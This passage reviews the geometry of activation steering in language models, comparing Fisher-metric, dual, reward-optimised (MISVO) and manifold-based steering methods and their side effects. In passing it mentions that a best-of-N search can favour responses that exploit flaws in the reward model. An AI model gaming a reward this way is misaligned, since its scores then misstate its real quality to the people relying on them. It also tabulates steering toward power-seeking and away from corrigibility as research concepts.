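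FishBack modifies the step δ*. The damped solution was often almost perpendicular to q, so reaching a target would have needed enormous steps. Wang and colleagues therefore keep the part of the solution perpendicular to q but fix its share of the step, so that every step makes an angle of about 73° with q on GPT-2 and 60° on the larger models. This ensures progress, but the steps are no longer optimal. On the larger models, the damped solution's median angle with q was only between 30° and 47°, so the fixed angle typically turned the steps further away from q than the damped solution did.

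### Leakage that the measure omits

The ratios in the table use D_neutral, which compares only the proportions among the neutral words and so misses any leak to them.

Suppose we split "friend" in the three-word model into "friend" at 0.15 and "neighbour" at 0.05, and give their unembedding vectors the same first coordinate. Euclidean steering at the output then multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. By the time the female share reaches 0.9, these two neutral words hold 0.953 of the probability, still in the ratio 3 to 1, so D_neutral is zero, but the full off-target divergence is 1.95 nats. A different edit might keep the gendered pair's total at 0.80 and change the two neutral words to 0.10 each. Its D_neutral is 0.13 nats, although its full off-target divergence is only 0.026 nats. The first edit therefore scores better on D_neutral, even though it distorts the distribution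 far more.

FishBack may well leak less than its competitors, because it minimises an approximation to the whole divergence, including the leak. But we can't tell from the ratios in the table whether it does.

### Predicting the advantage in advance

Picozzi tested the same kind of step, but replaced the probe with the log-odds between two continuations of a prompt, such as a true and a false answer. He took q to be the gradient of those log-odds, so the method requires a differentiable objective but no word pairs or trained probe.

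He also predicted how much the metric would help before steering anything. For a direction u, the KL cost per unit of squared change in the objective is proportional to

Π(u) = uᵀGu / (q·u)²

The predicted advantage is Π(q), the value for Euclidean steering, divided by Π for the damped step. With no damping, this ratio is about 5.4 at the starting point of the three-word model.

The test covered 11 models from six families, with three objectives and three depths. Picozzi scaled both kinds of step until they produced the same actual change in the objective, then compared the KL divergences of the whole output. Of 3,564 planned comparisons, 3,515 were usable. The predictions used no fitted constant, and the median ratio of measured to predicted advantage was 0.967. This result is stronger than the earlier check that the quadratic formula predicts KL divergence, because it shows that the formula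 also predicts which cases will benefit and by how much.

For larger changes he recomputed both directions after every step and summed the KL divergences between successive outputs. Over 216 prompts, this sum was about 11 to 127 times smaller for the paths that used the metric than for the Euclidean paths. The sum depends on how finely a path is divided, because halving a short step cuts its divergence to a quarter, so it isn't the divergence between the start and the end.

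Two further experiments, closer to practical uses, tested small instruction-tuned Qwen models on concepts that have no counterfactual word pairs. The original tests of dual steering did not cover such concepts. At equal average changes in behaviour, off-target divergence was 8 to 74 times lower for reducing sycophancy, 30 to 190 times lower for preferring true statements about capital cities, and 4 to 550 times lower for writing style.

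In the other experiment, Picozzi edited facts in GPT-2 using CounterFact, a collection of false statements that researchers try to write into a model. For each of 30 statements, he computed one vector and added it whenever a prompt matched a rule for that fact. Both methods raised the log-odds of the new answer over the old one by 5 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 148. The Euclidean edit disturbed the other tokens more than the other method did in all 30 cases, on average by a factor of 10.57 (95% interval 8.5 to 13.4). He also computed updates that carry over to prompts not used to compute them.

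### Why the two sets of figures differ

FishBack's metric-only ratios lie between 1.3 and 2.5, while Picozzi's averages lie between about 7 and 12, depending on depth. Both compare the natural gradient with the plain gradient q, so Picozzi's higher ratios are not due to a weaker baseline.

Part of the answer is probably the size of the change. Picozzi's long paths raised the log-odds by at most 0.4 nats, which would take a probability from 10% to about 14%. Moving a concept from 0.1 to 0.9, as FishBack might, takes 4.4 nats. The three-word model shows how the advantage shrinks even when the least-cost path is exact:

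| Female share, starting from 0.1 | KL, Euclidean steering | KL, least-cost path | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a tiny increase | – | – | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 0.29 | 3.7 |
| 0.9 | 3.36 | 1.41 | 2.4 |

In Picozzi's data, the measured advantage also fell, from 92% to 76% of the prediction, as he made the intervention ten times larger. But his factual edits were large and still gave a tenfold advantage, so the size of the intervention can't be the whole explanation.

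The measures also differ, because Picozzi's 3,515 comparisons, unlike FishBack's, count every change in the output, including leakage. Another likely cause is that FishBack fixes the angle, while Picozzi uses the damped solution without adjusting it.

The vectors that define the concept also differ. Picozzi differentiates the exact log-odds he wants to change. Wang and colleagues use the primal mean difference as their probe. This probably narrows the gap, because adding that vector already worked fairly well at the output.

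On GPT-2, the difference in damping is in the wrong direction for heavier damping to explain the differing results. Picozzi typically sets α to 1% of the largest eigenvalue of G, while Wang and colleagues use the median positive eigenvalue, which on GPT-2 is several orders of magnitude smaller relative to the largest. Nobody has yet varied these choices one at a time on the same model and prompts.

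### How few directions matter

The metric can help only if some directions in h affect the output far more than others, and in practice some do. Effective rank counts the directions that matter, using the entropy of the eigenvalues. It equals the number of coordinates if all the eigenvalues are equal, and one if a single eigenvalue dominates. On GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found a median effective rank for G of 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11, out of 768. On the two larger models it was between 3 and 6 out of 4,096, though they could measure it only within the 50 or so directions they had estimated.

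Kerce (2026), in *Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers*, found a similar concentration in a different quantity, the output formula H = Cov(γ given λ) computed at intermediate layers without the Jacobian. In standard transformers, the effective rank of H was 8 out of 516. Kerce then compared four designs with the same vocabulary and number of parameters, which differed in whether they included each of two changes. One change, stream separation, divides the single vector that normally passes from layer to layer into separate streams. The other trains every layer to predict the next token. Stream separation raised the effective rank by up to 22, and the extra training helped less.

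A low effective rank leaves a lot of room for improvement over Euclidean steering, which is how Wang and colleagues interpret it. It also means that a concept may lie mostly in directions that the metric can barely measure, where the damping term dominates and the step becomes Euclidean again. Kerce stresses this danger and warns that linear safety interventions depend on good conditioning at the layer they modify.

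Kerce also found that the cosine between a concept's primal and dual directions predicts how well steering works at a layer, with a threshold near 0.3. In the three-word model, the cosine between the two mean differences, (2.20, −4.39) and (1.28, 0), is about 0.45. The threshold comes from small models built for the study, and it doesn't necessarily carry over to G because Kerce's H leaves out the later layers.

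### Why the benefit changes with depth

In Picozzi's 11 models, the average advantage was 11.8 a quarter of the way through the network, 11.1 at the halfway point and 6.6 at three quarters. Wang and colleagues saw a sharper drop on the larger models. They ran 18 tests per layer, one for each concept and competing method, and left out those with too few cases. At the early and middle layers, 10 to 18 of these tests were significant. At the deepest layers, about three quarters of the way through, only 1 was significant on Llama and 2 on Qwen, and the gain from the metric alone was no longer significant. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an unrelated kind of geometry, the crowding of feature directions. Crowding predicted steering difficulty best at shallow to middle depth.

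These results seem to conflict with those of Park and colleagues, who found that dual steering helps at the last vector. But GPT-2 Small doesn't fit the trend. Its number of significant tests rose with depth, from 10 of 16 at layer 3 to all 18 at layer 11, and the model has only 12 layers. So the correction did help close to the output in the one model that Wang and colleagues tested there.

Their explanation for the larger models is that the eigenvalues of G become more equal with depth. If the largest eigenvalue of a metric is κ times the smallest, the squared length of the Euclidean step under that metric is at most (1 + κ)²/(4κ) times that of the shortest step with the same effect on the concept. In the three-word model κ is about 61, so the limit is 15.7, and the ratio for the probe is 5.4. The ratio depends on how q is spread over the eigenvectors, and it is 1 if q lies along a single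 eigenvector.

On Qwen, κ did fall by a factor of about 40 between the first layer tested and the last. On Llama, however, it was 4,000 at layer 16 and 3,900 at layer 24, yet the number of significant tests still fell from 10 to 1. A κ of 3,900 would also allow a gain of nearly a thousandfold, so the evenness of G can't explain the drop on Llama. The spread of q may matter more. At the deepest layers, a rough measure of how far the concept lay in directions where G is large correlated with the gain at 0.50 on Llama and 0.62 on Qwen.

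Some of the loss at depth may also come from FishBack's implementation, which fixes the angle of the step, and not from the network. Among steps with the same effect on the probe, the quadratic cost is a parabola in the tangent of the angle with q, so a step at 60° beats the Euclidean step, at 0°, only if the best angle is above about 41°. The median angles of the damped solutions were 45°, 41° and 35° at Llama's three layers, and 47°, 41° and 30° at Qwen's, so only the deepest layers were clearly below the threshold. On GPT-2 the threshold is 58°, and the median angles at all four layers were above it, which matches the gains found there. The calculation is rough because it uses medians and the damped metric, and Qwen's middle layer showed a clear gain even though its median angle was about at the threshold.

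The choice of vector may contribute too. Closer to the output, J approaches the identity, so Euclidean steering along JJᵀβ approaches adding β to λ. Wang and colleagues use the primal mean difference as β, which is a stronger Euclidean baseline than the dual mean difference that Park and colleagues used in their main comparison.

A smaller advantage near the output can therefore mean that Euclidean steering improves, not that the least-cost step gets worse. Ratios alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases. That would require steering the same model toward the same concept at every layer up to the last, and reporting each method's absolute side effects, including leakage.

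## What happens when the steered model writes more than one token?

The theorem behind dual steering limits the change in a single next-token distribution. To write text, a language model draws a token from that distribution, appends it, and computes a new representation from the longer text. If steering makes the model write "mother" where it would have written "father", every later prediction starts from a different context. Park and colleagues did not test steering over more than one token, so the evidence comes from two other lines of work that use the same metric.

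### The divergence between whole texts

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log-ratio between two models' probabilities is a sum over tokens. Averaging that sum over the texts that the steered model writes gives the sequence-level KL divergence:

D(steered‖original) = Σ_t E[D(P_λ_t+u_t‖P_λ_t)]

Here u_t is the vector added to the representation λ_t at position t. The expectation is over the preceding tokens, sampled from the steered model.

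For example, suppose a model writes two words, and the first is "father" with probability 0.9 or "mother" with probability 0.1. Steering at the first position makes them equally likely, which changes the distribution by 0.511 nats. Steering at the second position changes the next distribution by 0.01 nats after "father" and by 0.50 nats after "mother". Averaged over the steered model's first words, the second word adds 0.255 nats, for a total of 0.766. Averaging over the original model's first words instead would understate the second word's contribution as 0.059 nats.

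Raising the probability of "mother" a little further changes the first word's own divergence. It also raises the second word's average divergence, by 0.49 nats per unit of probability, although the second word's steering vector stays the same. This increase is the extra term in the sequence-level gradient. It arises because steering an early token changes how often the model reaches contexts where later steering produces a larger divergence.

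If we steer only the first word, the later terms are all zero. The model may go on to write "she" instead of "he", but it does so exactly as the original model would after "mother".

### Putting the original model first

Dual steering minimises the divergence whose first argument is the original distribution. The expectation then runs over texts from the original model, which steering can't alter, so the extra term disappears. Each steered representation affects only its own term in the sum. So if we require a certain probe score after every possible beginning of a text, dual steering at each step also minimises the divergence between the original and steered distributions over whole texts. This follows from the definitions and the first half of the theorem, though Park and colleagues do not state it. The result holds for steering just before the softmax, since a change at an earlier layer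 can also reach later positions through attention.

The drawback is that this order gives little weight to contexts that only the steered model reaches often. In the example, "mother" would count for 0.1 of the average even though the steered model writes it half the time.

The second half of the theorem, on side effects, is harder to extend to longer texts. It relies on counterfactual pairs, so each passage about a father would have to be matched with an otherwise identical passage about a mother.

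### A Fisher penalty on the steering vectors

Entesari and colleagues put the steered model first. Their method, Minimally Invasive Steering Vector Optimization (MISVO), uses no probe. It looks for vectors u_1, u_2 and so on, one per position, that raise a reward, and it subtracts the penalty

½ Σ_t u_t·H̄_t u_t

where H̄_t is the Fisher matrix at position t, averaged over responses from the original model. This is the local approximation to KL divergence, applied at every position.

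For each prompt, the search runs as follows:

1. Start with all the steering vectors at zero and sample K responses.
2. Score each response and subtract the average score of the others.
3. Multiply this difference by γ_y − φ, where y is the token that the response has at position t, and average over the responses. The result, g_t, estimates the gradient of the reward.
4. Add 0.1 × (g_t − H̄_t u_t) to u_t, sample K new responses and repeat, for N rounds in all.
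5. Return the best response from any round.

The responses from the first round also supply the estimate of H̄_t, so it needs no extra sampling.

If the search ran until the reward and the penalty balanced, u_t would equal H̄_t⁻¹g_t, which is the direction of a dual steering step with the reward gradient in place of the probe. But 16 rounds may not be enough to reach that balance. In the three-word model, with a constant reward gradient that has equal components along both eigenvectors of H, 16 rounds would move λ only about 2.8 times as far along the eigenvector with the smaller eigenvalue as along the other. The balanced solution would move it 61 times as far.

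### What the fixed penalty leaves out

Entesari and colleagues prove that the gradient of the sequence-level KL with respect to u_t has two parts:

E[H(λ_t + u_t) u_t] + E[(γ_y − φ) × D_later]

The first part is the direct effect on the current token. Differentiating the token's divergence, A(λ) − A(λ + u) + φ(λ + u)·u, gives exactly H(λ + u)u. The second part is the extra term, where D_later is the divergence over the text after token y. Both expectations are over texts from the steered model.

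Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, had derived the same split for training. They warn that common training code omits the second part. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, the divergence fell faster with the second part included. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) also separate the two effects.

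MISVO omits it too, and also computes H on the original model's distributions and texts. Entesari and colleagues bound the total error by

3B³‖u_t‖² + √V B³‖u_t‖ Σ_τ<t ‖u_τ‖ + B³ Σ_τ>t ‖u_τ‖²

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and B is the largest singular value of the matrix of unembedding vectors. Every term contains a product of two steering lengths, while the penalty's gradient, H̄_t u_t, contains only one. Halving all the vectors therefore halves the gradient but cuts the bound on the error to a quarter. In this sense the fixed penalty matches the full gradient to first order.

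The bound also grows with the length of the text. For 512 tokens, a vocabulary of 262,000 and steering vectors of equal length, the bound at the last position is smaller than the largest possible gradient only if no logit changes by more than about four millionths. The actual error may be far smaller than this worst-case bound, but the theorem doesn't establish that for steering of a useful size.

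One of their experiments suggests that the steps were too large for the approximation to be exact. They compared the fixed matrix with two versions that used texts from the steered model. All three should behave alike when the steps are small, but the average rewards were 9.26 for the fixed matrix and 9.06 and 8.92 for the others. This spread of 0.34 is large compared with the standard deviation of 0.04 between random seeds for MISVO in the main experiment. However, each version was run only once, and the fixed matrix scored best even though it is the least exact.

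### Rewards on two tasks

Entesari and colleagues tested MISVO on 500 prompts from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) and 120 programming problems from MBPP+. A small reward model scored the SHP responses, and the MBPP+ score was the percentage of unit tests passed. Responses could be up to 512 tokens long. The two comparison methods generated the same number of responses per prompt, 256 for the two smaller models and 1,024 for the larger ones. Best-of-N samples all its responses from the original model and keeps the best. Like MISVO, AISP steers just before the softmax, but it tries random perturbations and gives more weight to those that led to high rewards.

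| Task and model | Best-of-N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, LFM2.5 1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| SHP, Gemma 3 4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| SHP, Llama 3 8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| SHP, Phi-4 14B | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| MBPP+, LFM2.5 1.2B | 70.3 | 67.5 | 73.9 |
| MBPP+, Gemma 3 4B | 73.9 | 74.2 | 76.1 |
| MBPP+, Llama 3 8B | 73.3 | 70.8 | 73.3 |

The figures are the best reward found for each prompt, averaged over three seeds. AISP's MBPP+ figures come from the better of two settings. MISVO had the highest average in six of the seven cases, including a tie with best-of-N on the last row. Its leads on the other two programming rows are about the size of its variation between seeds (2.7 and 2.1 points).

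A search that keeps the best of hundreds of responses can succeed even if the steered model hasn't improved. For the smallest model on SHP, though, the average reward within each round also rose under MISVO, so the steering itself helped in that case.

Entesari and colleagues also measured diversity, which falls when a response repeats short word sequences, and coherence, the similarity between embeddings of the prompt and the response. On SHP, MISVO's diversity was slightly higher than that of best-of-N for every model, and coherence differed by at most 0.017. On MBPP+, MISVO's diversity was equal to that of best-of-N or up to 0.025 lower. These measures can detect loops and changes of topic, but not false statements or responses that exploit flaws in the reward model. Such exploitation is a risk on SHP, where the same reward model guided the search and scored the result.

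MISVO took about twice as long per prompt as best-of-N and used about three times as much memory. On Gemma, MISVO took 167 seconds and used 38.8 GB, while best-of-N took 79 seconds and used 12.2 GB. Best-of-N could therefore have sampled about twice as many responses in the same time, but Entesari and colleagues did not test this.

### The Fisher penalty against a Euclidean one

The test most relevant to the geometry used 100 SHP prompts and the smallest model. It replaced the Fisher penalty with several alternatives, including a penalty on the vectors' squared Euclidean length. The KL column sums the per-token divergences over responses that the original model wrote.

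| Method | Reward | Length of steering | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| no penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| estimated sequence-level KL as penalty | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| Euclidean penalty | 8.39 | 48 | 0.92 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| best-of-256 | 8.89 | – | – |

MISVO achieved a higher reward than unpenalised steering, with less than a third of the KL divergence. Its vectors were shorter, but if KL divergence grew with the square of their length, that would explain only about a twofold reduction.

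The comparison with the Euclidean penalty is much less informative. That penalty kept the vectors to a seventh of the length of MISVO's, so the two methods steered the model by very different amounts. Entesari and colleagues report one setting for each, but a fair test would vary the strength of both penalties and compare rewards at equal KL. The Euclidean method's low reward is also odd, because sampling 256 responses from a barely steered model should do about as well as best-of-256. Relative to squared length, its vectors caused about as much divergence as MISVO's.

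The estimated sequence-level KL includes the term that MISVO drops, yet it did worse on both reward and divergence. Noise is a plausible reason, since the estimate depends on only a few sampled texts, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

"Minimally invasive" is also relative. Choosing the best of 256 responses multiplies any response's probability by at most 256, so its sequence-level KL is at most log 256, or about 5.5 nats. MISVO's 47.5 nats is not a small change, although it is a different measure, taken on the original model's texts.

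### Reusing one edit on new prompts

MISVO starts from scratch for every prompt. Picozzi tested whether one edit could work for many prompts, using four models with 410 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The goals were to make the models prefer true statements and avoid sycophancy. Picozzi measured each by the log-odds between two continuations.

For each goal, he averaged the gradient of the log-odds over four "donor" prompts and the pullback metric G over four "reference" prompts, whose continuations the edit should not change. He then added the same resulting vector to eight new prompts, only at the last position of each prompt and at one point a little under halfway through the network. For comparison, he computed a Euclidean edit and one that averaged G over the donor prompts.

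He scaled all three edits to raise the donors' log-odds by 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 nats. The edit that used the reference metric raised the average log-odds on the new prompts in all 24 combinations of model, goal and size. Its KL divergence, summed over the tokens of the reference continuations, was 2.9 to 6.3 times lower than the Euclidean edit's and at least 2.1 times lower than that of the edit that used the donors' metric. The benefit therefore depends on measuring the geometry in the contexts one wants to protect.

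The effects were small. The largest donor change multiplied the odds by 1.22, and the weakest average effect on new prompts raised them by about 1.3%. Picozzi matched the edits on the donors but not on the new prompts, so the ratios for the new prompts don't compare side effects at equal success. Picozzi also used the same reference prompts to define the metric and to test for side effects.

Picozzi fed the steered model fixed reference continuations instead of letting it write its own, and compared the predictions at each token, a procedure called teacher forcing. This detects how an edit to the prompt affects later positions through attention, but it leaves out the effect of any different words the steered model would have written.

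### Tests still to run

Neither study measured the sequence-level KL, although it is simple to estimate by sampling texts from the steered model and averaging the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for each text. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) comes close by scoring steered responses under the unsteered model, but it uses only their first 50 tokens because lengths vary. One of the paper's methods lengthened responses from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 when steering strongly toward compassion. Sequence-level KL adds up over tokens, so a comparison should also report response length.

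A low divergence also doesn't guarantee good writing. No human readers or independent judges rated open-ended responses in these experiments, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters. The evaluation suite in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* covers language quality, task ability, safety and reliability, and could be used to compare steering directly with prompting and fine-tuning.

Dual steering would first need a rule for when to steer, since its tests covered only contexts where one of the concept's words was already expected next. Steering verb tense at every token would also disturb articles and punctuation, and these disturbances would accumulate.

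## Should the geometry be read from outputs or from activations?

The Fisher metric, at the output or carried back to an earlier layer, measures an edit by how much it changes the next-token distribution. It does not measure whether any text would produce the edited activation. Several groups started from this concern in 2026. A network's later layers learned to process activations from real text, so an activation far from all of those may lead to erratic output. On this view, good steering keeps activations near those the model normally produces, and one should fit the geometry to a sample of them.

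In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a language model's activations traced a curve as the mean of the distribution it had to predict went from 300 to 700. Steering in a straight line between two parts of the curve produced predictions far from any of these distributions. Steering along a spline, a smooth curve fitted to the activations, kept the predictions much closer to the target.

### Three metrics, three paths

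Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, put both views into one frame. A metric on activation space determines the shortest path between any two activations, so choosing how to steer from one to the other amounts to choosing a metric. They define three:

- The flat metric is the identity matrix, and its shortest paths are straight lines.
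- The density metric is the identity divided by a·p(h) + b, where p(h) is the density of natural activations at h, and a and b are positive constants. Crossing a region where activations are rare costs more, so the shortest path bends to avoid it.
- The pullback metric carries a distance between outputs back through the later layers, and adds a small multiple of the identity.

They measure output distance with the Hellinger distance, which is the Euclidean distance between the square roots of two sets of probabilities, divided by √2. For small steps, it is proportional to the distance given by the Fisher metric. However, they apply it to a reduced distribution with, for example, one probability for each day of the week and one for all other words combined.

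At any point, the density metric is a multiple of the identity, so it scales small steps equally in every direction. The shortest small step that changes a probe's score by a given amount is therefore the Euclidean one. Density can only affect longer paths, whereas the Fisher metric changes even the first step. In their experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a curve to the activations and moved along it, rather than computing shortest paths under the density metric.

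### Days, months, letters and ages

Researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32. They reduced the activations to the 64 directions of greatest variation, averaged the results for each correct answer, and fitted a spline through the averages. The spline forms a closed loop for days and months and an open curve for letters and ages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output distributions in the same way.

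To steer from one answer to another, they replaced the activation with each of 50 points along a path. At each point they measured the output's distance from the nearest point on the curve of natural outputs, using −log Σ√(pq), which is zero when the distributions p and q are identical. The departure in the table is the sum of these distances over the path.

| | Days | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
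| Correlation with output distances, along the activation curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with output distances, straight lines | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Departure from natural outputs, curved path | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Departure from natural outputs, straight path | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Match to the activation curve (R²), path found from outputs | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
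| Match to the activation curve (R²), straight path | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

On average, the curved path departed from natural outputs 2.8 times less than the straight path did. The curved path moved probability from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and so on. On the straight path, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

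In the reverse experiment (the last two rows), Wurgaft and colleagues took a path along the curve of natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The activations they found resembled the activation curve more than a straight line did.

In another experiment, the model read a random walk of 2,048 words on a 5 × 5 grid whose squares had been assigned arbitrary words. The activations formed a curved sheet, and steering along one of its two coordinates moved the prediction along the grid's rows or columns with little effect on the other coordinate. A single steering vector can't provide this kind of control over a set of ordered values.

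### How much of the agreement is built in?

Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the work, points out that the geometries of activations and outputs need not have matched. At the last vector, λ, however, a match would normally be guaranteed, because each softmax distribution belongs to only one λ, so any path that reproduces the natural outputs in full is the natural path. The weekday experiment is more informative because it compares only eight probabilities, and many activations in layer 28 could produce the same eight. But Wurgaft and colleagues searched for the output-based path in only 32 of the directions in which natural activations vary most, so that path already depends on activation data.

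In another experiment, the match owes more to how the outputs were defined. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next video frame of a car in a valley, and found a correlation of 0.996 between distances along the two curves, against 0.06 for straight lines. The "outputs" here were probabilities for the car's position rather than the predicted frames. They computed these probabilities from the activation's distances to 128 points on the activation curve. Since the activation has only 64 coordinates, the probabilities determine it, at least locally. An activation that reproduces the natural probabilities must therefore normally lie close to the curve.

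The same experiment also shows the clearest disagreement between the two geometries. When the target was the shortest path through all possible distributions, not just natural ones, the activations that produced it left the activation curve. The two geometries therefore agreed only when each had a curve fitted to data.

Suppose a model that answers "Monday" gives it probability 0.8 and gives Sunday and Tuesday 0.1 each, and that the other days follow the same pattern. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, the natural curve passes between Tuesday and Wednesday, with about 0.45 on each and 0.05 each on Monday and Thursday. An even mixture of the endpoints instead gives Monday and Thursday 0.4 each. The mixture's KL divergence from either endpoint is log 2 (0.69 nats), while the natural midpoint's is over 2 nats. A geometry of least change therefore leads to the mixture, which is the kind of jump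 that Wurgaft and colleagues count as a fault.

Either preference can be reasonable, depending on the goal. Someone who only wants the final answer to be Thursday doesn't need Tuesday and Wednesday. But moving an age or a position part of the way requires the values in between, which a mixture of the extremes doesn't provide.

### Learning the metric from distances

Fitting a spline requires labelled averages and an advance decision about whether the values form a line or a loop. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) remove both requirements in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*. They train an encoder, a small network that turns an activation into a short list of numbers, so that the ordinary distance between two encodings matches a target distance. The target can be a distance between activations, based on random walks among nearest neighbours, or the Hellinger distance between outputs. Pulling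 the encoder's distance back to activation space gives a metric, and a numerical search finds the shortest path under this metric. The version that uses outputs needs a list of the concept's words but no prompt labels.

They used the same four tasks and the same layer, in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares their main method, an encoder trained on output distances, with a straight line and a labelled spline. The figures are comparable only within a column.

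| | Days | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from natural outputs, straight | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Departure, spline | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Departure, learned metric | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
| Final probability of target, straight or spline | 0.049 | 0.128 | 0.060 | 0.138 |
| Final probability of target, learned metric | 0.202 | 0.467 | 0.074 | 0.785 |

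The methods differ in the last two rows because they insert the final activation differently. The metric cannot explain the difference, since all paths between two activations end at the same activation. The learned method replaced all 4,096 coordinates of the activation, while the straight line and the spline changed only 64 directions and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge this difference.

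Wurgaft and colleagues did the reverse. Their straight path replaced the whole activation, and their curved path changed only the 64 directions. So in both papers, the better method differed from its baseline both in its path and in how much of the activation it replaced. When Oozeer and colleagues inserted the straight line and the spline in the same way, the two departed from natural outputs by almost equal amounts. This doesn't refute the case for curves, because neither path steered the model properly on the weekday task, where a weekday was the most likely word at only 4–5% of the points. Testing both paths with both kinds of replacement would show how much of the original 2.8-fold advantage came from the curve.

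For the weekdays, Oozeer and colleagues also computed the exact pullback metric by differentiating through the last layers. The path found with this metric departed from natural outputs by 0.0085, the same as the path found with the learned encoder, and points on the two paths differed by an average of 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. The encoder took about 30 seconds per pair, compared with three minutes for the exact metric. This suggests that the encoder is a good substitute, although both searches began from the same straight line and would also agree if neither moved far from it.

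The learned metric did worse than the baselines on letters and ages. Oozeer and colleagues leave the reason open. The metric may have been trained too little, or the problem may be the output distance. Hellinger distance reaches its maximum of 1 when two distributions don't overlap, so an answer of 36 may be as far from 45 as from 91. The distance therefore barely reflects the order of distant values, and a path that minimises it need not pass through the ages in between. The learned path passed through only 14% of them, compared with 95% for the spline, which has the order built in.

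Encoders trained on activation distances did not steer at all, but encoders trained on output distances did no better when they were also limited to the 64 directions. The failure therefore isn't evidence against activation-based geometry.

### Curved steering for behaviours

Unlike weekdays, concepts such as power-seeking lack a known order and a word for each value. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) fit a curved geometry to such concepts using only examples with and without the behaviour.

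They first tried to measure how curved the activation space is. They trained several autoencoders, networks that compress an activation into a few latent coordinates and then reconstruct it, and used the reconstructions to define lengths. For 500 pairs of activations per concept, they divided the length of the shortest path between the two activations by the straight-line distance. The ratio was often well above 1 and differed between concepts, so they concluded that the space is not flat.

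The ratio doesn't establish this, because its numerator is a length in activation space and its denominator is a distance between latent coordinates. If reconstruction tripled every length, the ratio would be 3 even in a flat space. Dividing by the straight-line distance between the reconstructed activations would avoid the problem.

The steering method uses kernel principal component analysis, which describes each activation by 20 coordinates that are polynomial functions of the original ones, usually of degree two or three. Raval and colleagues then

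1. compute the average coordinates of the two classes and take the difference as the steering direction;
2. convert the current activation to these coordinates and add a multiple of that direction;
3. map the result back to an activation, which is possible only approximately;
4. add back whatever part of the original activation the 20 coordinates had failed to capture.

A constant step in the new coordinates displaces each starting activation differently. With polynomials of degree one, the method reduces to ordinary linear steering within the leading directions.

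In two small models, they compared it with adding the difference of means. For the first four concepts, the table gives the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that matches the behaviour. For the other four, it gives the increase in a language-model judge's score out of 100.

| Concept | Llama-3.2-1B, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, linear |
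|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

The curved method won seven of the eight comparisons on multiple-choice questions, but only three of the eight on open-ended writing, with one tie. On Phi, the linear baseline barely changed any choices, so the size of the advantage there is hard to interpret. The table measures only how strongly each method can push a model, not whether the curved method has fewer side effects, which is the main claim for dual steering.

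Raval and colleagues got better evidence that curvature matters by using artificial data, whose curvature they could set. They placed two classes on patches of a sphere in 512 dimensions. The two methods performed alike on nearly flat patches, but on strongly curved ones linear steering moved points about three times as far off the surface as the other method did.

### What each geometry leaves out

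The model's weights and the current context determine the output metric, so it needs no sample of activations and no decision about the shape of a concept. It also has a proof of what it minimises. Wang and colleagues object that the fitted methods have no such guarantee. A fitted curve also depends on interpolation. The weekday loop was fitted using 49 prompts and seven averages, and since no day falls between Tuesday and Wednesday, there are no natural activations there to check it against.

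Fitted methods also retain some Euclidean choices. Under a linear change of coordinates, a spline through given points at given parameter values transforms along with the points. But the reduction to 64 directions depends on the coordinates, because stretching the space changes which directions vary most. Curveball steering also depends on them, because its polynomials use ordinary inner products.

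An edit can also move an activation a long way while barely changing the next-token distribution. Suppose the probe's gradient has equal components in two directions, and the pullback metric G is 1 along one and 0.01 along the other. Without damping, the step that changes the probe's output by a given amount with the least divergence under G goes 100 times as far in the second direction, because the next token hardly depends on it. If later tokens do depend on that direction, or if natural activations vary little along it, the edit may do damage that G doesn't measure. Damping limits such steps but doesn't distinguish typical activations from unusual ones.

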